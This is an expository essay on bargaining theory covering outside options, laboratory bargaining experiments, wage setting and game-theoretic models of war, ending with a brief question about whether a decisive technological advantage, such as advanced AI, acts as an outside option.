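In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider how threats could affect the long-term future. They are hopeful about trade between groups with different moral views. If one group mainly wants to preserve nature on Earth and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings, each can get nearly everything it wants. But the same differences in values let one party threaten another with little loss to itself. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them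 unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

Nash's threat game shows how much Alice could gain from such a threat. Suppose mistreating the animals would use up 1 unit of her resources, and Bob would give up 20 units to prevent it. If she can commit to carrying out the threat, her share rises by half the difference between these amounts, or 9.5 units. The less she cares about what Bob values, the less she loses by carrying out the threat, so a party that shared his concern for animals would find such a threat much harder to make.

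In Nash's theory Bob would lose resources, but no animals would suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that someone might carry out a threat, for example after parties make incompatible commitments like those in DiGiovanni's model. On many moral views, bad outcomes count for more than good ones of the same size, or take fewer resources to produce. Most of the future's value could then be lost even if groups spent only a small fraction of their resources on carrying out threats. In a summary of the essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill writes that the future could even end up worse than nothing.

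Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the best values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A legal system might ban extortion, but they doubt that every group would agree to one that worked, or that it would last. Their doubt seems reasonable, since groups that expect to gain from threats would want compensation for giving them up. They do not estimate how likely any of this is, and say they have not looked into the problem in depth.

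## How people bargain when they can walk away

An experimenter can give one bargainer an alternative, raise its value, and see whether the deals change before the alternative becomes worth taking. Binmore and colleagues used such an experiment in 1989 to compare the outside option principle with the conventional method, which uses the outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's solution.

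In the earlier examples, where the total is 100, a bargainer with an outside option of 40 gets 50 under the outside option principle and 70 under the split-the-difference rule. A bargainer with an outside option of 70 gets 70 under the principle and 85 under the rule. Binmore and colleagues found that the principle predicted the deals in their experiment better than the split-the-difference rule did.

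This is good evidence against the conventional method, but equal splits are weak evidence for the reasoning behind the principle. People often divide money equally because it seems fair or obvious, whatever their alternatives are. The principle predicts the same division when the option is 40. An option of 70 is a better test because its holder would lose money by accepting half. A person who wanted to be fair might suggest splitting the surplus equally, which would give the holder 85.

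Experiments can also separate strategy from habit by keeping the alternatives the same and changing how the talks can end. In *Do people exploit their bargaining power?*, Binmore, Morgan and colleagues (1991) compared talks that a player could choose to end with talks that could end by chance. In theory, an alternative worth 40 should raise its holder's share only when the talks can end by chance. If players simply preferred equal division, they would reach the same deals in both cases.

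Binmore and colleagues concluded from this and their other experiments that people facing a new bargaining problem start with equal division as an obvious compromise, but can turn to strategic calculation once they understand the game. They also found that some people defended their new behaviour as fair. Asking bargainers whether a deal was fair may therefore reveal little about why they made it.

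In a 2005 experiment, Randolph Sloof tested the effect of rules about who may leave by comparing two markets described by Shaked, the bazaar and the "hi tech" market, where a party can also leave after making an offer. The theory predicts that the first proposer gets much more in the hi-tech market, because the other party can no longer gain by threatening delay. Sloof found qualified support for this prediction.

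The results of a larger experiment by Kahn and Murnighan (1993) fit the theory less well. According to *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), the experiment varied five features of an alternating-offers game: the discount factor, the risk of breakdown, the value of the second player's outside option, whether a player could leave, and who made the first offer. Each had two settings, which gave 32 versions of the game and 16 different predictions. Behaviour changed in the predicted direction across versions, but by only 48 to 88 per cent as much as predicted, depending on whether it is measured by the players' payoffs or their opening demands. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players who had one seemed to expect this.

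In *Gaming with Fairness*, a review of alternating-offers experiments, Zwick and Mak report that Kahn and Murnighan thought the theory failed to explain even the qualitative differences between versions. That judgement seems too harsh if behaviour moved by at least half the predicted amount on most measures, but the theory clearly did not predict the actual deals.

### A worthless option that changed the deal

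Under the principle, the option to leave and get nothing should not affect a party that expects to get something by staying. In an experiment published in 1994, Eythan Weg and Rami Zwick found that it had a large effect.

Two people took turns proposing how to divide $20. Each round of delay cost one of them $2.00 and the other $0.10. With fixed costs like these, Rubinstein's theory predicts that the low-cost player gets the whole sum if that player proposes first. In some games the players could also quit, but then both got nothing and still owed the costs they had run up. Nobody could make money by quitting, so the theory predicts the same deals with and without this option.

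The players repeated the game, which gave them some chance to learn. By the third time they played as first proposer, low-cost players got at least 80 per cent of the money in 59 per cent of the games without the quit option, but in none of the games with it. A quarter of them demanded $18 or more without the option, and a quarter demanded $14 or more with it. The high-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games, so the low-cost players were mostly responding to the possibility that their opponents would quit, which few of them had experienced.

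Zwick and Mak attribute this to whether the weaker party can remove the inequality on its own. Without the quit option, a high-cost player who keeps refusing falls further behind, since each round costs that player twenty times as much. Quitting leaves both players with nothing apart from their costs, which a player who resents a low offer may prefer.

The same idea may explain why two ways of making delay costly had such different effects in the laboratory. In one experiment, Weg and colleagues had people bargain over 60 Israeli shekels that lost value with each refusal. In theory, the first proposer should have received 91 per cent when the discount factors were 0.90 for the proposer and 0.50 for the other player, and 18 per cent when the factors were reversed. But the average final offer gave the first proposer more in the second case than in the first, and the players did not get closer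 to the prediction with practice. The results were much closer to equal monetary payoffs.

In a similar experiment with fixed costs, Amnon Rapoport and colleagues had people divide 30 shekels when each round cost one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. Experienced low-cost players generally got about what the theory predicted, even though the predicted divisions were extreme. People followed the predictions of Rubinstein's game more closely under fixed costs than under discounting, although fixed costs had looked like the less plausible version. A stubborn player can eventually reduce both shares to almost nothing under discounting, whereas stubbornness under fixed costs makes the division more unequal.

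These results are consistent with the logic of the principle if payoffs include resentment as well as money. A player who would rather have nothing than accept $2 while the other takes $18 values quitting more than the deal, so the outside option binds. But this makes the principle harder to apply, because the money alone doesn't show whether an outside option binds. The problem is probably worst where the predicted deal is very unequal, because a party expecting about half has much less reason to leave for nothing.

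### The pull of an equal split

Disagreement payoffs have often had less effect in the laboratory than Nash's solution predicts. In Anbarci and Feltovich's *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013), people bargained with a series of different opponents. For each round, the computer drew new disagreement payoffs, between 5 and 45 per cent of the total, and everybody knew both payoffs and the size of the total.

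Some pairs played Nash's demand game, in which each player makes a single demand, and others exchanged offers freely until a deadline. An extra £1 in a player's disagreement payoff raised that player's share by about 20p in the demand game and 30p in free bargaining, compared with the 50p implied by the split-the-difference rule. An extra £1 for the opponent lowered the player's share by similarly small amounts.

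The weak response persisted in later rounds and when the stakes were moderately higher. Anbarci and Feltovich show that a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can explain this response, but risk aversion cannot.

None of these disagreement payoffs exceeded half of the total, so an equal split always left both players better off than no deal. This was not true for every pair in the 2017 experiment, which Anbarci and Feltovich ran with 176 people at the University of Aberdeen. Players earned their disagreement payoffs by converting strings of letters into numbers for five minutes, at 15p a string, and then bargained over £10. Some had shorter strings and could earn more. In about a quarter of the pairs, one player earned more than £5 and would have been worse off with an equal split than with no deal.

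The table shows the results for pairs that reached agreement. "Response" is the amount by which a player's share rises with each extra pound of that player's own disagreement payoff, plus the amount by which it falls with each extra pound of the opponent's. Under the split-the-difference rule, each amount is one half, so the response should be 1.

| | Response | Equal splits, as a share of agreements |
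|---|---|---|
| Single demands, neither payoff above half | 0.25 | 54% |
| Single demands, one payoff above half | 0.72 | 5% |
| Free offers, neither payoff above half | 0.68 | 42% |
| Free offers, one payoff above half | 0.87 | 8% |

Players who made a single demand without knowing the other's demand stayed close to an equal split when they could. Half is an easy guess at what the other player will ask for, and a wrong guess could make both of them lose the deal. Only 62 per cent of pairs agreed in this game, compared with 80 per cent when they could exchange offers for two minutes. The estimate in the last row of the table is close enough to 1 that the experiment cannot rule out a full response.

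Anbarci and Feltovich take that last result to mean that people exploit their bargaining position almost fully, as Nash's solution predicts. But the outside option principle also predicts a response of 1 when one payoff is above half, although only changes in that payoff should produce it.

When neither disagreement payoff is above half, the outside option principle predicts a response of 0. The observed response was 0.68, which is closer to the prediction of Nash's solution. This makes sense, because the money on the table did not shrink during the two minutes and both players got their disagreement payoffs if time ran out. Unlike the players in Rubinstein's game, they could not hold out indefinitely. The experiment therefore gives some support to the split-the-difference rule in a setting where it ought to apply, although players still tended strongly toward equal division.

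People sometimes agree to an equal split even when they could get more alone. In a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, one party could have had about 80 per cent of the total without an agreement, while the other would have had little or nothing. Many pairs still divided the total equally. They bargained face to face and had to sign a record of their agreement together, which probably made it embarrassing to insist on more. In the Aberdeen experiment, where players were anonymous, few gave up money this way.

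In a 1985 follow-up, Hoffman and Spitzer let some players earn the better position by winning a game of skill. Earning the position mattered less than whether players read in the instructions that it was acceptable to use their advantage. Even players who had won their position and received this instruction got less on average than they would have had without a deal. Those results are hard to reconcile with either theory if people care only about money, but they may reflect the effect of bargaining face to face more than the effect of alternatives.

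### Fairness and learning

The dispute over these experiments began in the 1980s with the single-offer game, in which people often refuse offers of less than half. Werner Güth and Reinhard Tietz concluded that "considerations of distributive justice seriously destroy the prospects of exploiting strategic power." On this view, more practice would not necessarily help, because people who refuse an unfair offer may already understand the game.

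Binmore and his colleagues thought that people keep a rule of thumb such as equal division only while it works. In a 2007 experiment, they had people play against robots programmed to settle on a particular outcome, such as an equal division or the most efficient one. When the people then played each other, they started with the outcome they had learned against the robots but gradually moved to an equilibrium of the game. The researchers compared this training to the upbringing that gives people their social norms before they enter a laboratory.

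The experiment shows that practice can displace a habit acquired an hour earlier. A norm followed since childhood might last longer. The weak response in Anbarci and Feltovich's 2013 experiment persisted in later rounds, and in 2017 the response rose only slightly between the first and last rounds of bargaining. But there were only five such rounds, which may be too few to test learning fairly.

Kahn and Murnighan's view was somewhere between these. They thought bargainers disliked being treated unfairly but, rather than trying to be fair to others, looked for the lowest offer the other party would accept. This could explain why bargainers with an advantage use some of it but stop well short of the predicted extreme.

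In 1999, Zwick and Chen tested whether the cost of refusing an unfair offer affects how often people refuse. They had pairs bargain over HK$50 and charged a fixed amount for each refusal, between HK$0.50 and HK$5 for one player and between HK$10 and HK$14.50 for the other. High-cost players sometimes refused an offer and then proposed a deal that would leave them with less than they had refused. They did this less often when refusal cost them more, and more often when it cost the other player more. They also did it less with experience, even though the low-cost players' opening demands had not fallen. So the weaker players learned to accept unequal deals, but they were still willing to pay a limited amount for fairness.

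Zwick and Mak regard the debate as a draw. They suggest that bargainers resent an advantage that comes from the rules, such as being the only one who can make an offer, but accept one that a party brings to the bargaining, such as a good outside option. Similarly, a basketball team would object to playing on a sloping court but not to facing taller opponents. An economist who tells her employer "another university will pay me 70" gives a reason that is hard to dismiss, unlike one who says "I get to make the last offer."

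This would help explain why the principle did well in 1989 while theories of who proposes first have often done badly. But it is a conjecture made after the results were known, and Hoffman and Spitzer's players had good alternatives but were reluctant to use them. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) still found no consensus between researchers who explain bargaining by strategy and those who explain it by concern for others.

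### What a worker gets by waiting

Economists who model wages have usually set the worker's disagreement payoff at the value of being unemployed and looking for another job. In a recession, other jobs are harder to find, so this value falls and the predicted wage falls with it. The lower wage encourages firms to keep hiring, so these models have difficulty explaining why unemployment rises so much.

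Robert Hall and Paul Milgrom argued in 2008 that the relevant alternative to agreement in wage bargaining is delay rather than separation. Once a firm has found a suitable worker, both would lose a lot by separating, so neither can credibly threaten to end the talks over a modest difference in pay. Either can credibly refuse an offer and make another one, though. What each side gets during a delay depends much less on the state of the labour market than what it would get by separating.

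Suppose a worker would produce 100 a day. Returning to job search is worth 60 a day to the worker. While the two sides disagree, the worker gets 40 a day and the firm gets nothing. The older models predict a wage of 80, or 75 if a recession lowers the value of searching to 50. In Hall and Milgrom's account, the wage is 70 in both cases, because the worker can do no better by leaving and still gets 40 by waiting.

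Hall and Milgrom also allow for some risk that the talks collapse, which restores part of the labour market's influence. If the breakdown rate equals the discount rate, the worker's disagreement payoff in this example is halfway between the payoff from waiting and the payoff from searching. The wage is then 75 before the recession and 72.50 during it, half the fall that the older models predict.

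### Austrian unemployment benefits

A change in unemployment benefits is a useful test of the older models because it alters what workers get without a job. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) used four large reforms of benefit levels in Austria and measured what happened to the wages of people who had jobs when the benefits changed. Comparing workers with high and low benefits would not have been enough, since benefits usually depend on past pay and better-paid workers differ in many other ways.

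Wages rose by less than one cent for each extra $1 of unemployment benefits, and the data rule out an increase of more than three cents. The standard Nash bargaining model predicts 24 to 48 cents. Jäger and colleagues found the same lack of response among low-paid workers and those likely to face long unemployment, for whom benefits should matter most. They also found it among workers hired out of unemployment.

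The outside option principle offers a simple explanation. Few people with a job would rather live on benefits, so benefits are an outside option that does not bind, and a moderate increase does not change that. The result also fits Hall and Milgrom's argument as applied to people who already have a job, because someone who is refused a raise normally keeps working at the old wage and collects no benefits during the dispute.

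Unemployed workers are a harder case for both explanations. They may be receiving benefits while they negotiate, which makes the benefits a deadlock payoff, and a higher deadlock payoff should raise the wage. Both explanations can still hold if workers would lose their benefits by refusing a job, or if negotiations are so short that nobody considers the income received during them. But Hall and Milgrom's argument alone does not imply that benefits have no effect on these workers' wages.

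There may also have been no bargaining, because many firms set a wage for a post and expect applicants to take it or leave it. Benefits can still affect wages set this way, since a firm that needs to attract unemployed people has to offer them more than they get without work. But the Austrian result would fit posted wages if firms set them mainly to compete with other employers or to keep pay consistent among their own staff.

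Workers might also be mistaken about their alternatives. A worker who does not know that benefits have risen, or who assumes that other firms pay about the same as their own, cannot use a better alternative in a negotiation. An employer also would not respond to an alternative it did not believe was real. Workers seem more likely to be wrong about pay at other firms than about benefits, which public rules set, but people with secure jobs may never look up those rules.

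The Austrian study is therefore strong evidence against using unemployment as the disagreement payoff, but much weaker evidence for any particular replacement. It also tests only half of the outside option principle, because testing the other half requires alternatives that workers would actually take.

### Offers from other employers

A better-paid job elsewhere is an obvious example of an outside option. The outside option principle predicts that the present employer will match the offer exactly if the worker is worth that much to it, and will ignore an offer below the current wage. A firm that posts fixed wages will let the worker leave even when matching would be profitable. A raise above the rival offer would suggest that the split-the-difference rule applies, or that the worker can make a credible final demand.

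Real raises are harder to sort in this way. After seeing a rival offer, an employer may pay more because it now thinks it underestimated the worker. The new job also differs in hours, location and prospects, so the same salary may not be worth the same to the worker. And workers who ask for outside offers may be the most willing to bargain, so their raises may be a poor guide to what others would get.

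A worker may get more than a rival offer under the split-the-difference rule, but also when the worker can leave after any refusal, as in *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation*. Evidence that firms sometimes pay above a rival offer would therefore not by itself show that they use the split-the-difference rule.

Employers have outside options as well. Volvo Trucks North America used the possibility of moving work from Virginia to Mexico to get its union to accept much lower wages. Halliburton, an oil services company, moved from Maryland to Mexico after its workers rejected its offers. The principle can explain the first case if moving was better for Volvo than paying the old wages. It cannot explain the second if both sides knew what the move was worth and a deal could have left both better off, because they should then have agreed. Perhaps the workers did not believe Halliburton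 would leave, or perhaps no wage they would accept was low enough to keep it.

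## Force as a way out of bargaining or as pressure within it

When Halliburton moved to Mexico, it did without its workers in Maryland, whereas a state that attacks its neighbour is trying to take what the two were bargaining over. Force resembles an outside option because a party can get something by it without the other's consent, but it also resembles a strike because it hurts both sides while it lasts. Theorists of war have described it in both ways, and the choice affects how much they predict a strong party will get.

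### War as a costly lottery

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war ends with and avoid the losses from fighting. So an explanation of war has to show what kept them from such an agreement, not just that one side expected to gain. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, call this view of war as a bargaining failure the modern paradigm.

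Suppose two parties dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, party 1 wins all of it with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. War costs party 1 c₁ and party 2 c₂, in the same units. If both value territory in proportion to its size, fighting is worth p − c₁ to party 1 and 1 − p − c₂ to party 2. Party 1 therefore prefers any share above p − c₁ to war, and party 2 prefers peace as long as party 1's share is below p + c₂. The bargaining range between these two limits has width c₁ + c₂, so it exists whenever war is costly.

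In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting has an expected value of $30 for each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The argument requires three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that party 1 would win. Second, neither side likes to gamble, which seems reasonable for leaders who could lose their state. Third, the parties can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon concedes that nobody in 1870 would have put two princes on the Spanish throne in alternate years, but he thinks money or concessions on other issues can usually make up for an object that is hard to split.

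War can still happen when both sides expect to win. If each player in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would demand at least $80 and no deal would be possible. Fearon argues that two fully rational states with the same information could not disagree about who would win. One must know something that the other does not, and it cannot simply say so, because a state that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate its strength. He also allows that a deal can fail because one side would later break it, for example when power is shifting.

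Fearon calls war an "outside option" in the $100 example. The bargaining range contains the deals that both sides prefer to war, but to find out which one they will choose, we have to specify how they bargain and when they can attack.

### Adding force to Rubinstein's game

Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, gave each party in the alternating-offers game the option to impose a settlement. A party that has just heard an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer, or use force, which ends the game. Powell meant this option to cover war as well as cases such as a litigant going to trial or a coalition partner forcing an election.

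The parties in this game already hold something when the talks begin. Let 1 be the total they could share per round, q what party 1 now gets per round, and b what the two now get in total per round, so party 2 gets b − q. If b is 1, as in most disputes over territory, one party can gain only at the other's expense. If b is below 1, an agreement would also create new value, for example by opening a closed border to trade.

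Here q and b − q are deadlock payoffs. Suppose for now that neither party can use force. With x as party 1's share when it proposes and y as its share when party 2 does, the indifference conditions now include a deadlock payoff for each party:

- for party 1, y = (1 − δ)q + δx;
- for party 2, 1 − x = (1 − δ)(b − q) + δ(1 − y).

Substituting the first into the second gives x = q + (1 − b)/(1 + δ) and y = q + δ(1 − b)/(1 + δ). As offers become more rapid, δ approaches 1 and both approach

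q + (1 − b)/2.

Party 1 keeps what it has and gets half of what the agreement adds. If party 1 now holds 0.3 and party 2 holds 0.5, b is 0.8, so the agreement adds 0.2 and party 1 ends up with 0.4. If b is 1, the agreement adds nothing and the existing division stays the same.

Powell calls a party dissatisfied if it would rather impose a settlement than accept what the other would offer in this game without force. Otherwise it is satisfied. That offer can be better than what the party has now. For example, a party that has 0.3, would be offered 0.4, and expects 0.35 from war is satisfied, although it would rather fight than keep 0.3.

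With rapid offers, at most one party can be dissatisfied. Let r be party 1's share without force. If both were dissatisfied, party 1's payoff from fighting, p − c₁, would be above r, and party 2's, 1 − p − c₂, would be above 1 − r. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 − c₁ − c₂ > 1, which is impossible if fighting costs anything.

The outside option principle applies when the outside option is war. If both parties are satisfied, neither can credibly threaten to fight, so the option of force does not affect the outcome. If party 1 is dissatisfied and everybody knows the costs of fighting, party 2 offers party 1 exactly the value it would get from fighting, and party 1 accepts.

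Suppose each party holds half of a territory, so that q = 0.5 and b = 1, and each would lose 0.1 from a war, whoever wins. If party 1 would win with probability 0.55, fighting is worth 0.45 to it, less than the half it already has, so its military advantage gains it no territory. If it would win with probability 0.7, fighting is worth 0.6, and party 2 must give up 0.1 of the territory to keep the peace. Party 2 is left with 0.4, twice the 0.2 it could expect from a war.

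The table adds two other chances of winning. Its last column shows the split-the-difference rule with the values of fighting as the disagreement payoffs.

| Party 1's chance of winning | Bargaining range for party 1's share | Party 1's share if war is an outside option | Party 1's share if war is the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
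| 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

If war is an outside option, the existing border stays where it is whenever it lies inside Fearon's range, and otherwise moves only to the nearest edge of the range. If war is the disagreement point, the deal is always in the middle of the range, wherever the border is now.

Existing holdings can therefore matter as much as armies in Powell's game. With a 0.7 chance of winning and the same costs, a party that holds 0.5 gets 0.6, and a party that holds 0.75 keeps 0.75. A party that holds 0.9 has to retreat to 0.8, because its opponent has only 0.1 and could expect 0.2 from a war.

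As with other outside options, the outcome depends on when a party can use force. In Powell's model, parties can attack only in reply to an offer. In an earlier model by Fearon, one state seizes territory and the other must accept the loss or go to war. A state with a 0.7 chance of winning could take 0.8 if it knew its opponent's costs, because the opponent could expect only 0.2 from fighting, net of those costs. This share is the upper end of the bargaining range and does not depend on the existing border.

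### When neither side knows the other's costs

Neither side fights in Powell's game if both know everything, so he assumes that each knows its own cost of fighting but not the other's, though they still agree on p. The satisfied party then has to guess how much will keep the other from attacking, and a lower offer saves territory but raises the risk of war.

A dissatisfied party either accepts the first offer it hears or fights, so the parties do not slowly learn about each other through a long exchange of offers. Suppose that some dissatisfied types of party 1, with different costs of fighting, all refused an offer and made a counteroffer. The type with the lowest cost among them has the most to gain from war. After the counteroffer, party 2 knows that it faces nobody tougher than this type, so it will never offer more than fighting is worth to this type. The type has delayed by a round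 and can gain nothing by waiting, so it would have done better to attack at once. The same argument then applies to the next toughest type, and so on.

Knowing this, party 2 in effect makes a single final offer, which is never less than party 1 would get without force. Powell shows that when rounds are short, the risk of war is almost the same if party 1 makes the first offer. The prediction is unusually definite for a game in which both sides have private information, but it is hard to take literally because governments in a crisis often exchange several demands before fighting starts.

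In *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996), Powell uses the model to settle an old argument about when war is least likely. The balance-of-power school holds that it is least likely when two states are equally strong. The preponderance-of-power school holds that it is least likely when one is much stronger, because the strong state does not need to fight and the weak one would not dare to. Powell points out that as a state weakens, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its opponent also demands more.

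To work out the net effect, he takes a case with b = 1 in which each side thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Suppose party 1 holds half the territory and would win with probability 0.7. If party 2's own cost is 0.2, it concedes nothing and accepts a 20 per cent risk of being attacked. If its cost is 0.8, it offers party 1 a share of 0.6, which reduces the risk to 10 per cent. Averaged over all the costs party 2 might have, the probability of war is 16 per cent. In general it is

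|p − q| − |p − q|²

as long as the gap between p and q is no more than one half. For larger gaps it stays at 25 per cent.

| Party 1's chance of winning | Probability of war if party 1 holds 0.5 | Probability of war if party 1 holds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 0% |

War is least likely when the division of territory that the parties expect from fighting matches the one they already have. An even balance of power is therefore safest when the territory is evenly divided. If one state holds four-fifths of the territory, the safest balance is one in which that state is stronger by the same proportion, and equal strength makes war more likely. One state's being much stronger is not enough to prevent war, because a strong state that holds little territory has the most to gain from fighting.

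The assumed costs, which are very high on average, affect the percentages but not the location of the minimum. If every possible cost is above some positive amount, there is no risk of war while the gap between p and q is smaller than that amount. When b is below 1, war is least likely where p equals q + (1 − b)/2, the share that party 1 would get without force. Powell also found that the risk need not rise steadily with the gap if the parties dislike risk and their positions are very unequal.

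The same reasoning applies to lawsuits. If the plaintiff could not go to court, the defendant would pay nothing, so only the plaintiff can be dissatisfied, and a stronger case makes a trial more likely. This contradicts the legal scholars George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who argued that clear-cut cases are the least likely to reach court.

Some historical studies of war found that equal power is safer, others found that preponderance is, and one found that the answer changed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Powell suggests that the results conflict because researchers generally did not account for what each state already held. This is plausible, but he had no good way to measure how much a state values the existing division, so his own prediction is just as hard to test.

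### Talking while fighting

Powell's game ends as soon as one party attacks. Wagner (2000), in *Bargaining and War*, objects that nearly all wars end because the two sides agree to stop while both could still fight. If so, war is part of the bargaining, and a model in which the parties choose once between a deal and a war is misleading.

Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of student notes that quotes the article at length, gives Wagner's argument against the lottery. Few historical wars resemble the lottery if it represents a fight to the finish that begins when a party refuses a final offer. If it instead summarizes what the parties expect from a war that they will end by agreement, then p − c₁ is partly the result of wartime bargaining, which a model should explain rather than take as given.

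Powell can answer some of this. He notes that a war in his model could end in any division of the territory, because parties who do not mind risk care only about the average outcome. But this leaves open what determines the average. If it depends on how the parties bargain during the war, it may change with their patience, their losses and what they hold, and we cannot find it by comparing armies.

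In Wagner's own model, the parties take turns making offers while they fight. If they never agreed, one side would eventually disarm the other. The value of an offer depends on which side would probably win, how long that would take, and how much the parties lose in each further period of fighting.

This case has the same structure as the earlier strike in which the firm might go bankrupt. A party's deadlock payoff is what it gets while the fighting continues, and a breakdown is the military collapse of one side, which occurs at rate λ. If both sides expect to fight until they agree, each party's disagreement payoff is the average of its deadlock and breakdown payoffs, weighted by the discount rate ρ and the collapse rate λ respectively, and the parties divide the surplus equally.

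Suppose each state again holds half of a territory that yields 1 a year. During the war each keeps its half but loses 0.2 a year to the fighting, so each has a deadlock payoff of 0.3. After a collapse, party 1 holds the whole territory with probability 0.7 and none of it otherwise. If λ equals ρ, the disagreement payoffs are 0.5 for party 1 and 0.3 for party 2. The surplus is 0.2, and party 1 gets 0.6.

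| | Party 1's share if its chance of winning is 0.55 | Party 1's share if its chance of winning is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| War as an exit that costs each side 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| War as a process, with no prospect of collapse (λ = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| War as a process, equal rates (λ = ρ) | 0.525 | 0.60 |
| War as a process, collapse rate nine times the discount rate (λ = 9ρ) | 0.545 | 0.68 |

The two figures of 0.60 match only by coincidence. In the first column, a small military edge gains party 1 nothing if war is an exit, but gains it something if war is a process that can end in collapse. There is no threshold in the second case, because party 1 only has to lose less than party 2 from each further round of fighting, even if it prefers the existing border to a whole war.

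The chance of winning also matters less when a collapse is far off. If neither army could ever break the other, party 1's 0.7 chance of winning would not affect the deal, which would depend only on how much each side suffers from day to day. As the expected time to a collapse shrinks, party 1's share approaches 0.7.

With full information, the parties in this calculation agree at once, so Wagner still has to explain why anybody fights. Drawing on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, he argues that the two sides begin with different expectations about a fight to the finish. Battles test these expectations, and the war can end once the expectations are close enough for both sides to prefer the same deal.

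Powell himself adopted this description in 2004, in work on how states learn while they fight. A fully rational state can learn from its opponent's offers as well as from the battlefield, so the two sides should settle quickly. Differing expectations therefore explain short wars better than long ones, since two governments are unlikely to need six or eight years of constant contact to find out how strong they are.

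### The power to hurt

Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, explains long wars without assuming private information. In his model, two states alternate offers, and either can attack after each refusal. By design, fighting is costly and brings no territory or chance of victory, and both states would rather have peace at the existing border.

For each pattern of behaviour that is stable in a single round of this conflict, there is an equilibrium in which the parties agree at once. Each gets its payoff from that round plus a share of the surplus, which is about half if offers come quickly and the parties are equally patient. If the stable pattern is peace, the payoffs from the round add up to the total, so there is no surplus to divide and the border does not move.

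But there are other equilibria, as in the strike model. Suppose each state holds 0.5. Party 2 could reduce party 1's income to 0.1 a round by fighting as hard as it can, and party 1 could likewise reduce party 2's to 0.3. If party 2 attacks after party 1 refuses an offer, but keeps the peace after its own refusals, the effective disagreement payoffs are 0.1 for party 1 and 0.5 for party 2, and party 1 gets 0.3. If instead party 1 attacks after party 2 refuses an offer, and keeps the peace after its own refusals, the payoffs are 0.5 and 0.3, and party 1 gets 0.6. As with the union's threat to strike, a state that failed to carry out its threat would get no more than it already has.

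Party 1 can therefore end up with anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Its ability to bear costs affects the low end of this range, and its ability to impose them affects the high end. If party 1 built shelters, so that party 2 could reduce its income only to 0.3, its worst deal would improve from 0.3 to 0.4. If it acquired bombers that could reduce party 2's income to 0.1, its best deal would improve from 0.6 to 0.7. Slantchev argues that earlier theories of war considered only the ability to bear costs.

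This range makes long wars possible because each side expects to get the worst deal in the range if it concedes early, as with the long strikes in Fernandez and Glazer's model. The same objection applies, and Slantchev admits that so many possible outcomes make the theory hard to test.

Slantchev uses historical cases as illustrations. In the summer of 1945, Japan's military leaders knew they could not win, but they had more than two million men under arms. They wanted to make an invasion so bloody that the United States would offer better terms. Slantchev thinks they gave up this plan mainly because the Soviet Union entered the war in August and quickly routed Japan's army in Manchuria, which showed how little damage the remaining forces could do. He thinks the atomic bombs mattered less.

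France fought on at Verdun in 1916 despite about 400,000 casualties, but surrendered in 1940 after about 90,000 deaths, by which time it could no longer do the Germans much harm. It could still have continued the war from Algiers, and in return for not doing so it got a promise that Germany would not use the French fleet.

These cases fit the lottery badly. A state with almost no chance of winning has a worthless outside option and should get nothing for it, yet Japan's leaders thought they could bargain with the losses they could still inflict, and France actually did. But Slantchev chose the cases to illustrate his argument, and the Japanese one does not quite match his model. Japan's leaders discovered that they had misjudged their own strength, whereas in the model everyone knows that strength from the beginning.

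### What it costs to start

States can usually still make a deal after a war has begun, so Fearon's label, "outside option," is wrong for most wars. The label would fit a war that disarmed the loser before the two sides could talk again, which a large enough technological lead might make possible.

Yet a state at peace has to decide whether to start a war, and it may not be able to undo that decision. Mobilisation, broken trade and the first battles can cause large losses that no later agreement will restore. Suppose that party 1 has a 0.7 chance of winning and that a collapse would come fairly soon, so that once fighting began the two would settle on 0.68 for party 1, as in the last row of the table above. If party 1 loses 0.1 by starting the war, going to war is worth 0.58 to it. While the two are still at peace, this is an outside option in Powell's sense. Party 1 now holds 0.5, so party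 2 has to offer it 0.58. If party 1 had only a 0.55 chance of winning, starting a war would be worth 0.445 to it, and the border would stay where it is.

The threshold therefore applies again, but its level depends on the loss from starting a war and on the bargain the parties would reach during it. If starting one caused no loss, party 1 could get the full 0.68 or 0.545 without a war. A blockade or a series of border raids, which a state can begin and end with little loss, comes close to this case and works much like a strike. An invasion is closer to an exit, even if the two sides keep talking after it begins.

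## Is a decisive technological advantage an outside option or a disagreement payoff?

A state with far better technology might win a war before its opponent could reply or negotiate, and some writers think the first state to develop sufficiently advanced AI could do this. The usual name for such an advantage, a "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition: an actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

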